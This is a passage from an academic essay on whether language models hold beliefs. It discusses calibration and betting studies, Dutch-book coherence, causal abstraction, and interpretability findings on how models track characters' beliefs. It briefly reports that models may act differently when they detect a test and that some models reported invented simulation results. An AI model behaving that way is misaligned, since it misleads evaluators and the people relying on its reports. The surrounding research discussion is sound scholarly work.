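Pal and colleagues also gave the models a search tool to use only when they were unsure of an answer, and in another test told them that their answers were wrong. In both tests, a model's confidence was only moderately related to whether it searched or kept its answer. Well-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims it considers 70 per cent likely turn out to be true.) *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models often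 stated their uncertainty accurately, but their decisions took little account of the cost of mistakes, even when the penalties were severe.

These findings conflict less than they seem to with Smolin and Wilder's result, because the tests use different standards. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 40 per cent and refuses a bet that would win two points or lose one. The bet has a positive expected value at any probability above one third, so Pal and colleagues would count the refusal as an inconsistency. But if the model always refuses such bets when its probability is below 50 per cent and accepts them when it is above, the main test in Smolin and Wilder would fit a cut-off of 50 per cent and predict every choice correctly.

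A shifted cut-off is a less convincing explanation of bets that go the wrong way more often than not. For those bets, the difference between the two studies' models probably matters more. The betting study used models from 2024 and 2025, none of which were among the nine that Smolin and Wilder tested. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models' answers fit together poorly. In addition, they had the models reason in writing before every answer, whereas one measure in the betting study allowed only a single letter. Running both tests on the same models would show whether these differences are enough to explain the results.

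Pal and colleagues suggest two causes for the gap, and think both are likely to contribute. Their measures of confidence may have missed the state that guides the models' actions, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. Each model mostly bet on the same side under two different rules for valuing money. This consistency might come from a hidden estimate, but a simple habit such as always backing the favourite would also produce it.

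### Probabilities that don't fit together

A believer's probabilities for related claims should also be consistent. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the bakery being open on Monday and 0.5 to it being closed, the two add up to 1.1. Probabilities are usually read as fair prices, so the model should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bakery is open and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it is closed. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back one dollar, losing ten cents whether the bakery is open or closed. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, which is possible only against probabilities that break the axioms of probability.

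Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts. They checked whether the probabilities of alternatives that cover every possibility add up to one, whether a broader event gets at least as high a probability as a narrower one it includes, and whether two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models failed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

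Filbry and colleagues conclude from this that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry a common representation from one chat to another. That's plausible, but the good results within a chat are weaker evidence of coherent belief than they seem, because a model that can read its earlier answer of 0.6 can get 0.4 by subtracting it from 1. Separate chats test whether the model gives matching answers without seeing its earlier answer.

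Smolin and Wilder also compared answers to separate prompts, but all the questions about a case concerned the same event, so their test would miss the fault in the bakery example. A model could act quite predictably on a probability of 0.6 when asked whether the bakery is open, and just as predictably on 0.5 when asked whether it is closed. An observer could explain each set of answers by a degree of belief, but would be wrong to assume that the second figure must be 0.4. This matters for any account that requires beliefs to cohere, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's.

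How much incoherence matters depends on how much coherence belief requires. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities. Smolin and Wilder observe that people's beliefs aren't consistent in this way. But people don't share all of the models' inconsistencies. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), changing the order of the questions altered the models' probabilities but not people's.

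A model's probabilities can also be coherent at any one time even if the model revises them badly. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' revisions departed from Bayes' rule. Depending on how the model was made to take in the evidence, its revisions were either nearly Bayesian or seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities represent the world poorly. A model may therefore use evidence well in ways that its explicit probabilities don't capture, which makes it harder to infer its beliefs from those probabilities.

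Written reasoning can make a model's probability judgements much more accurate. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and laboratory tests, gave models the exact probabilities linking them, and compared the models' conclusions with the correct calculation. Without reasoning, the models were far off after a few test results, but newer models that reasoned first got very close to the correct probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem? (2025)* also reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently. Incoherence in a weak model, or in one that had to answer at once, is therefore little evidence of how a strong model behaves after reasoning.

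### The lookup table

Even perfectly coherent answers would not show how a model produces them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as the people who wrote the conversations, but it only looks up lines. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

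A lookup table for the experiment by Smolin and Wilder would need only 24,000 entries for each model (16 questions × 500 cases × three domains). A program that stored and returned GPT-5.6 Terra's answers would get exactly Terra's scores. It would match Terra even in the tests of transfer, because they require the observer's equation, rather than the program, to generalise to new framings and domains. Yet nothing in the table plays the role of a belief about a patient. Changing one entry would leave the other 15 answers about that patient the same.

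Such a table would have no answer for a 501st patient, and a table covering every possible prompt could not exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network that gives sensible answers about new patients must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block's imaginary machine is enough to refute the claim that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in the right way, but behaviour can still be good evidence about a real system with limited storage.

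But a system that doesn't use a table may still lack a single state that guides all its answers. Imagine 16 doctors, each of whom answers one of the 16 questions about every patient without talking to the others. If they are all competent, one number per patient will predict most of their answers because they have all read the same notes, even though no doctor's belief explains another's answer. A network could similarly have separate routines for estimating, screening and betting, each of which works directly from the patient's profile. In the statistical model, z accounts for whatever the answers have in common, but the actual cause could be the profile.

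One further experiment counts against the simplest version of this alternative. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about the same case several times, and then put the 16 questions to each model separately after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces, although the case was the same throughout. The answers must therefore share something besides the profile. It could be an internal estimate, but it could also be the written reasoning, which the model can reread before each answer. (This experiment also bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a conversation.)

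### Starting from behaviour

In their May 2026 draft, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin with behaviour. They object to calling an internal state a belief whenever it matches a list of the features of belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, because too many different states would match. For instance, they argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, a difference that shows in how the attitude changes with the stakes.

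Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude found that it can represent a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. While Claude is writing a line to end with one word, such as "hat", an alternative such as "cat" can also influence the line. This could mean that Claude hasn't committed to "hat" in the way a person commits to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan available while carrying out the first, and let it influence what they do. The internal evidence fits both readings, and they think that only looking at more of the system's behaviour could decide between them.

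They also describe a case from neuroscience where studying behaviour led researchers to a mechanism. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. Watching the fish catch prey then showed that such signals mainly serve for communication, while prey produces signals that reach only a small part of the body. When researchers applied these localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

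Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's natural environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the text already in the conversation. Their example is *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), in which models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, their stated views shifted and their choices changed to match. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this without deciding whether the models have beliefs. That helps someone who wants to know when to trust a model, but it leaves open whether belief explains the shift.

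One recommended standard is the severe test, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's experiment is a fairly severe test of the claim that a model behaves as if it had a degree of belief, because a model with unrelated answers would do badly and weaker models did worse. The same experiment is a poor test of the claim that one internal state produces the answers, because sixteen separate routines could also pass it.

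An explanation by belief is better supported when a model answers many kinds of question consistently, because training is then less likely to have given it a separate routine for each and kept them all in agreement. But any finite set of observations is compatible with several mechanisms, some of which would produce different behaviour in untested settings. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Researchers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning either. When Filbry and colleagues set problems that required a computer simulation but provided no means of running one, models sometimes reported invented results.

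Friedman and Duede are right to start with behaviour, since researchers can use behavioural work to decide what to look for inside a network, and they don't reject such searches. Smolin and Wilder also present their method as a way to specify the behaviour whose mechanism others might find. If one internal state carries z, raising it should push all 16 answers about a patient in the direction the equation predicts. If the network relies on separate routines, researchers should be able to change how it bets without changing its stated probability.

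## How can an abstract causal description be matched to a network?

A child who adds 17 and 25 gets 12 from the units, writes down the 2, carries the 1 and ends up with 42. A calculator also gives 42, and an engineer wants to know whether it carries as the child does. She finds a part that might hold the carried digit and runs the calculator on 11 + 21, where there is nothing to carry. Then she runs it on 17 + 25, but replaces that part's state with its state from 11 + 21. If she has the right part and the calculator does carry, the display should show 32, which is what the child's method gives when a 0 replaces the carried 1.

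Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind such tests. A simpler description is a causal abstraction of a detailed system when corresponding changes to the two always have corresponding effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this relation to define when a physical system carries out a given computation. An early proposal required only that the system's states could be mapped onto the computation's states so that the steps matched. Critics argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation, and causal abstraction makes this requirement exact.

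### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of other variables. Column addition is a causal model, with the carried digit as one of its variables. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and whose weights supply the rules. Researchers can therefore propose a causal model with only a few variables as a high-level description of the more detailed network.

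An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from a run on a different input, called the donor. In the engineer's test, for example, the original input is 17 + 25 and the donor is 11 + 21. Because the value comes from a real run, it puts the part in a state that the part can reach without intervention.

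To compare a network with a high-level model, researchers need an alignment map. For each high-level variable, the map picks out a group of activations and gives a rule for translating their values into a value of that variable. Together these rules translate a state of the network into a state of the high-level model. Call this translation τ. They also translate interventions, since fixing a group of activations amounts to fixing the corresponding variable. Call this second translation ω. If L is the network, H is the high-level model and Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, then H is an abstraction of L when

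τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(Hⱼ), where j = ω(i),

for every intervention i that the map translates. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. The two must come out the same. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition requires matching answers on ordinary inputs, but it requires a great deal more as well.

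A high-level model, like a Ramsey sentence, specifies states by their causes and effects. Applying Lewis's method to a network requires something like an alignment map, which is a proposal about which of the network's states fill those causal roles.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which a network receives four binary digits in two pairs and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. In (1,1,0,0), the digits in each pair are equal, so the answer is "same". In (1,1,1,0), only the digits in the first pair are equal, so the answer is "different".

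The high-level model has three "same or different" gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B₁ compares the first two digits, gate B₂ compares the last two, and gate C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. All the weights are 1, −1 or 0, except for the last two, which are −0.99:

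- **First hidden layer:** h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- **Second hidden layer:** k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- **Output:** y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The alignment map pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and translates their values as 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. It does the same for B₂ with h₃ and h₄. It pairs C with y, and translates zero as "same" and any positive number as "different".

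For the input (1,1,1,0), the first hidden layer is (0,0,1,0) and the second is (0,1,0,1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different". In the high-level model, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is also "different".

A donor input that begins (1,0) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, whatever its last two digits are. The intervention copies these values into the run on (1,1,1,0), so the first hidden layer becomes (1,0,1,0) and the second becomes (0,0,1,1). The weighted total is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, or "same". The high-level model predicts this output, because the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0, and B₂ is already 0, so the two are equal. "Same" is the wrong answer for the input, which is still (1,1,1,0), just as 32 was the wrong answer in the calculator example.

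We can check every such swap. Each of the two pairs of units in the first hidden layer can only be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), so there are nine combinations. The output is 0.01 when exactly one pair is (0,0) and 0 otherwise, as the three gates require.

The match fails if someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1. The map would translate this as "equal", but the later layers would respond as they do to a mismatch. No input produces these values, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a map to leave some values untranslated, so the abstraction covers only states the network can reach.

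The interventions provide evidence about how the network computes its answers that the outputs alone could not. The right answer is "same" whenever the number of 1s is even, so a network could get all 16 inputs right by counting the 1s. It could also compare the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compare the results. This network can't be using the second method, because its hidden units are all at zero for both (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). The first and third digits match only in (0,0,0,0), so the hidden layers don't encode whether they match.

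The high-level model leaves out much of the network's detail, and we can specify exactly what it omits. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that any alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. Here the map drops the second hidden layer, merges h₁ and h₂ into B₁, and treats (1,0) and (0,1) as the same value. Another network could differ in all these respects and still fit the three gates. Multiple realisation then means precisely that one high-level model is an abstraction of several networks.

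### Turning the axes

The units in this network match the gates because someone chose the weights by hand. In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over many activations, each of which also helps represent other variables. Swapping single units can then fail to give the predicted result even when the high-level model is right.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the problem with a network that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Between the inputs and the output are two units that hold the inputs in coordinates turned through 20 degrees:

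y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output rule rotates the coordinates back, adds them, and gives 1 if the sum is 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher guesses that y₁ carries x₁. She runs the network on the original input (0,1), which puts the units at (0.34, 0.94), and replaces y₁ with 0.94, its value on the donor input (1,0). If her guess were right, the network would now behave as it does on (1,1) and output 1. Instead, the units are at (0.94, 0.94), the sum after rotating back is about 1.77, and the output is 0.

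The network encodes x₁ along the direction (0.94, −0.34), which involves both units. Swapping only the component along that direction changes the units' values to (1.28, 0.60), the same values that the input (1,1) produces, and the output is 1.

Nobody knows the right angle in advance in a network with thousands of dimensions, so researchers look for it with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose a place in the network and start from an arbitrary rotation of its activations. For many pairs of inputs, a program swaps a few of the rotated coordinates from the donor run into the original run, lets the network finish, and compares the output with the one that the high-level model predicts. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement, and repeats. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If h is the original vector, d is the donor's vector and P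 projects onto the chosen directions, each swap replaces h with

h′ = Pd + (I − P)h

so that the chosen part comes from the donor and everything else stays as it was.

Real networks seldom match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction. This figure depends on which pairs they use. In the network with three gates, the swap leaves B₁ unchanged for half of all random pairs, so swapping something irrelevant would already score 50 per cent. Pairs for which the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output make a much better test.

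A high score has two further weaknesses. The search optimises for directions that change the output, so it might find some that the network doesn't normally use. It also matters that the search is limited to rotations, because if the alignment map is unrestricted, a match exists for almost any network.

### How a model keeps track of what characters know

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. In one of the stories they gave the model, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt ends by asking what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. It also gives rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the right answer is otherwise "unknown".

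The 70B model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly, and 92 per cent when the story also mentioned who could see whom. Most of the smaller models did worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35 and 9 per cent, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96 and 91, about the same as the 70B model. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model under study had answered the questions correctly.

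Prakash and colleagues proposed a high-level model that works as follows when neither character sees what the other does:

1. **Ordering.** Each character, object and drink gets a mark that records whether it is the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink.
2. **Binding.** The marks for a character and an object are stored with the mark for the drink that goes with them. A question about Carla and the cup supplies the marks "second character" and "second object", and these lead to "second drink".
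3. **Answer.** The mark "second drink" leads to the word "coffee".

Binding and answering both use what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket torn in two. One half stays with the coat, and whoever holds the other half can collect the coat later. In the model, the address is the half that stays, the pointer is the half that travels, and the payload is the coat. The address and the pointer are copies of the same information, such as the mark for Carla.

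Attention heads match a pointer with its address. At the later position, a head multiplies the running vector by one matrix to get a query q, and at each earlier position it multiplies the running vector by another matrix to get a key k. The share of attention that an earlier position receives is proportional to exp(q·k/√n), where n is the length of q and k. A pointer and its address produce a query and a key with a large dot product, so the head attends mostly to the position with the address and copies the payload stored there to the later position. This arrangement suits a model that processes the whole story before the question, because the model can store payloads with their addresses and match them to pointers only when a question requires it.

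The clearest evidence comes from the answer step. The original story is the one about beer and coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the donor story, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup contains tea. Prakash and colleagues replaced the running vector at the last token of the prompt, a colon, with the donor's, one layer at a time.

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector carries the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap consistently produced "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. If the vector had carried the word, the answer would have been "tea", and if it had carried nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee". But the answer to the donor story is the first drink mentioned, and in the original story the first drink is beer. The vector at these layers therefore carries the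 mark "first drink", and the model retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56.

The swaps also worked when Prakash and colleagues limited them to a small subspace. They found this subspace with a method related to distributed alignment search. The method computes a fixed set of directions from the activations, then learns which of them to swap.

To test the binding step, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the donor story, and did the same for "coffee". Because the words were the same, the swap could affect the answer only through other information in the vectors. On the proposed account, "beer" should now have the marks for the second character, object and drink, so the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. The answer did change to "beer", most reliably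 for swaps between layers 33 and 38.

The ordering marks first appear at the names of the characters and objects. If the pointer and the address are both copied from there, swapping the marks at the names should change both together, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. In a further experiment, this swap had little effect on the answers. But when Prakash and colleagues held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the addresses kept their old marks, the answer switched to the other drink between layers 20 and 34. Both results would be hard to explain if the model simply associated "Carla" with "coffee".

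### When one character can see another

In a version of the story where Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model handles this case with another lookback, in which the sentence about who sees whom gets its own mark.

The experiment paired original stories, in which one character couldn't see the other, with donor stories in which he could. It tested whether replacing vectors from the original story with those from the donor changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the vectors for the sentence about visibility worked only between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both sets of vectors did. The model would have to match information held in the two sets of vectors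 for this explanation to hold, but it would explain the gap well, since replacing only one set would leave the two mismatched.

It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. It may retrieve the mark for the observed character, which would let the model find that character's drink. Blocking attention to earlier sentences gave some support for this, but stories with two characters can't settle it.

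The account is unusually complete for a model of this size, but it has gaps by the standard of Machamer and colleagues, who require every arrow in a mechanism to stand for a known activity. The experiments show where the ordering marks are but not how the early layers compute them. They also used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain its mistakes.

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The Qwen model also showed it with three characters when none of them could see the others. When three characters could see one another, none of the models they tried could reliably answer questions about them.

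They also tried some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The marks had similar effects at similar layers, but the model encoded them in quite different subspaces. Different subspaces can therefore fill the same role even within one network. A researcher who identified "first drink" with a particular direction in the restaurant stories would miss it in BigToM, although an explanation in terms of its role would still hold. For a belief, this would count against Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, but not against Lewis's account.

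The high-level model for the simplest restaurant stories contains nothing specific to belief. The same ordering and binding steps would also produce the answer to "What did Carla put in the cup?" Characters in these stories are either right about a container or have no belief about it, so studying how the network separates beliefs from facts requires stories in which the two conflict.

### Keeping belief apart from reality

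Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two statements varied at random, so the model couldn't reliably answer correctly by repeating the last colour. The main experiments covered models with 7 or 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

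Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace that controls the model's answer about what colour Anna believes the cup is. When they replaced its contents with those from a story about another colour, the answer changed to that colour. The same subspace had 87 to 95 per cent as much control over the answer about the cup's real colour. It seems to hold a colour regardless of whom the colour is attributed to, although one might expect a model to store the believed and real colours separately.

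The slot also holds beliefs that the text doesn't state. In some stories, Anna saw one person paint the cup but missed a later repainting, so the model had to infer what she believed. In the base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, at 74 to 97 per cent of full strength. The two kinds of belief have different sources, however. Changing whom the character had seen changed the inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases, whereas adding a sentence about what she saw almost never changed a stated one. Steele and colleagues suggest that when the model has to infer the belief, it fills the slot using the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues found.

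A second subspace, at the end of the question, separates belief from reality. Steele and colleagues call it a router. To find out what it carries, they copied it from a sentence about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour. Suppose the donor sentence is about a man who believes that a door is green, and the question is "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour, red. The answer would become "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or "blue", the believed colour of the cup, if it carried an instruction to report the belief. In every case the answer became the believed colour of the original object. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router worked well in place of the other.

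A search can find directions that the network doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also ran the models without a donor and removed the router. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing other subspaces of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model relies on the routers when it runs without intervention.

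One of their results also shows why Harding's distinction between carrying information and using it matters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activations at a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the slot that controls the answer works the same way for both, so a researcher with only the probe might have wrongly concluded that the model keeps the two apart at that point.

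These experiments use a few sentence patterns and mostly colours, so they are controlled tests of a mechanism rather than a survey of how models understand belief. A secondary check on the copied routers also failed in the Qwen models, which Steele and colleagues attribute to slightly unusual activations in the donor sentences. The routers may be part of the lookback mechanism, close to its pointers, but testing this would require an experiment on the attention heads themselves.

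### Other people's beliefs and the model's own

Both studies explain how a model handles other people's beliefs. They don't explain what the model itself believes or show that it believes anything. A reader of *Romeo and Juliet* can report that Romeo believes Juliet is dead without believing that she is, and Llama can likewise report Carla's belief about her cup. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs.

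The "reality" in their stories doesn't show that a model believes anything either. There is no cup, and a model can complete "In fact the cup is" with "red" merely by supposing that the prompt is true. The routers therefore distinguish between two claims in a text, but not between believing a claim and supposing it, which is the difference Chalmers wants an interpreter to find.

A case is closer to the model's own beliefs when the model learned the fact in training and the prompt contradicts it. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of James, who believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Models sometimes answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, and "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is.

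In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one attention head cut accuracy from 86 to 34 per cent on questions about what someone believes, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100 per cent. This suggests that when a person's belief conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model uses different parts to report the belief and to give the learned answer. An AI system designed and ran these experiments, so they need independent confirmation. They also don't test whether the state that helps the model give the learned answer also guides its inferences and choices, so they don't establish that the heads carry beliefs.

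## Does a functional explanation need a mechanistic one beneath it?

Prakash and colleagues explained Llama's answers about Carla's cup by marks that the model assigns, stores and looks up, and they also found the layers and subspaces that carry the marks. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the explanation could have been complete if they had worked out the same steps from the model's answers alone, or whether it would have been unfinished until someone found the parts. The disagreement matters for explanations that cite beliefs, because people gave them for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about the brain.

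### The argument from multiple realisation

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Putnam imagines a board with two holes, a square with one-inch sides and a circle one inch across. A rigid peg with a square end, just under an inch wide, passes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg's shape explains why, since its diagonal is well over an inch. A physicist could in principle calculate the same result from the position and motion of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thinks this would be a poor explanation at best, because it doesn't separate the one relevant fact from billions of irrelevant details. The explanation by shape also works for pegs of wood, steel or plastic.

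Fodor made a similar point about laws in *Special Sciences* (1974). Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, applies to coins, banknotes and strings of shells, which have nothing in common physically that would explain it. An economist who described every payment only in physical terms would miss the law.

Applied to belief, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Different mechanisms can fill the same functional role.
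2. A good explanation cites what makes a difference to the behaviour and leaves out what doesn't.
3. If two mechanisms fill the same role, replacing one with the other makes no difference to the behaviour.
4. A good explanation can therefore cite the role and leave out the mechanism.

There is some evidence for the first premise from inside a single network, since Llama used different subspaces for the same marks in two sets of stories. (Small networks that learn to add on a clock face by different procedures are a weaker example. They share a mapping from inputs to outputs, but the states in between have different roles.)

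The third premise is the weakest. Two mechanisms may have the same effects in every described case and still differ in speed, typical mistakes or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Some psychofunctionalists define the role finely enough to include all of these, but then far fewer mechanisms fill it. The argument works best for behaviour that the described role fully covers.

Cummins's defence of functional analysis doesn't depend on multiple realisation. Even if only one kind of mechanism could bake a cake, a recipe would still show how simple steps in the right order add up to baking it. On his view, explaining how the cook can stir is a further task.

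### Functional analyses as sketches

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, reject the view that functional explanations are independent of mechanistic ones. They regard a functional analysis as a sketch of a mechanism, meaning a mechanistic explanation with some parts left out.

Their argument relies on the fact that several analyses usually fit the same capacity. The calculator might get 42 from 17 + 25 by carrying a 1, by counting up or by finding the sum in a stored table. An analysis in terms of carrying explains how a calculator could add, but it explains how this one adds only if it is true of this one. Piccinini and Craver hold that an analysis is true of a system only if the system has components with the capacities that the analysis lists, such as one that holds the carried digit. On their view, an engineer who says that the calculator carries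 is already making a claim about its components, even if she can't yet identify them, and identifying them would complete her explanation.

Piccinini and Craver accept that mechanistic explanations omit details, so one explanation can cover many systems whose parts are built differently at lower levels. They can therefore accept multiple realisation and still deny that functional explanation is independent of mechanistic explanation. Cummins's cook seems to be a counterexample, since the whole cook performs each step, though a defender of the sketch view can reply that something in the cook has to keep track of which step comes next.

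In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), Daniel Weiskopf defends independence, arguing that a psychological model can describe real causes even if its elements don't correspond to identifiable parts of the brain. For example, a model of how people sort objects into categories might include a memory of past examples and a process that compares new objects with them. The same brain tissue might support both, along with many other functions. If the model still correctly predicts what people would do in different circumstances and what would change their behavior, Weiskopf thinks it meets the usual standards for an explanation. On his view, the model isn't a sketch of a mechanism, because the brain may have no corresponding parts with which to complete it.

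Egan's mathematical explanations are even further from mechanism sketches. She explains that the brainstem network integrates eye velocity, but she doesn't list any component capacities that someone could match to the network's parts.

Weiskopf and his opponents agree that a functional analysis can be false of a system that behaves exactly as the analysis predicts, and that facts about the system's internal causes make the analysis true or false. They disagree about whether those causes have to be distinct parts, and about whether identifying the parts improves the functional explanation or provides a second one.

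Whether Weiskopf's account or Piccinini and Craver's better fits neural networks depends largely on whether a direction in activation space counts as a part. A direction may involve thousands of units, each of which also helps to carry other information. If directions aren't parts, few of the variables that researchers have found in language models belong to parts, and Weiskopf's description fits those models well. If they are, an alignment map identifies exactly the components that Piccinini and Craver want. Counting a direction as a part seems reasonable, because researchers can change it separately and observe the effects, as they can with an ion channel. But the explanation then depends heavily on the alignment map, and researchers can choose a map that matches a network to almost anything.

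### A stone that runs a program

Philosophers had already met this problem with ordinary objects. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a stone in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If A stands for 10 or 12 degrees and B for 11 or 13, the stone passes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used groupings of this kind to argue that every ordinary physical object implements every simple program without inputs. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If they are right, saying that a system carries out a certain computation does not explain its behaviour, because the wall carries out that computation too.

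Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the grouping of temperatures fits only what the stone happened to do, whereas a real implementation must also match what the system would have done from other starting states. But he saw that an object with a clock and a dial could meet this requirement, because each setting of the dial starts a new series of states, and someone can choose a new grouping for each series. So he also required separate parts with matching causal relations, which there is no reason to think a stone has.

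Causal abstraction includes this requirement, but it does not rule out modern cases like the stone if the alignment map may take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network that performs a task can then be matched perfectly, under every interchange intervention, to any algorithm for that task.

### How the theorem works

Sutter and colleagues let an alignment map re-describe the activations in each layer using any one-to-one function. The rotations used in distributed alignment search are a special case. The map then assigns some of the new coordinates to the variables of the high-level model and leaves the rest unused. The theorem has five assumptions:

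1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
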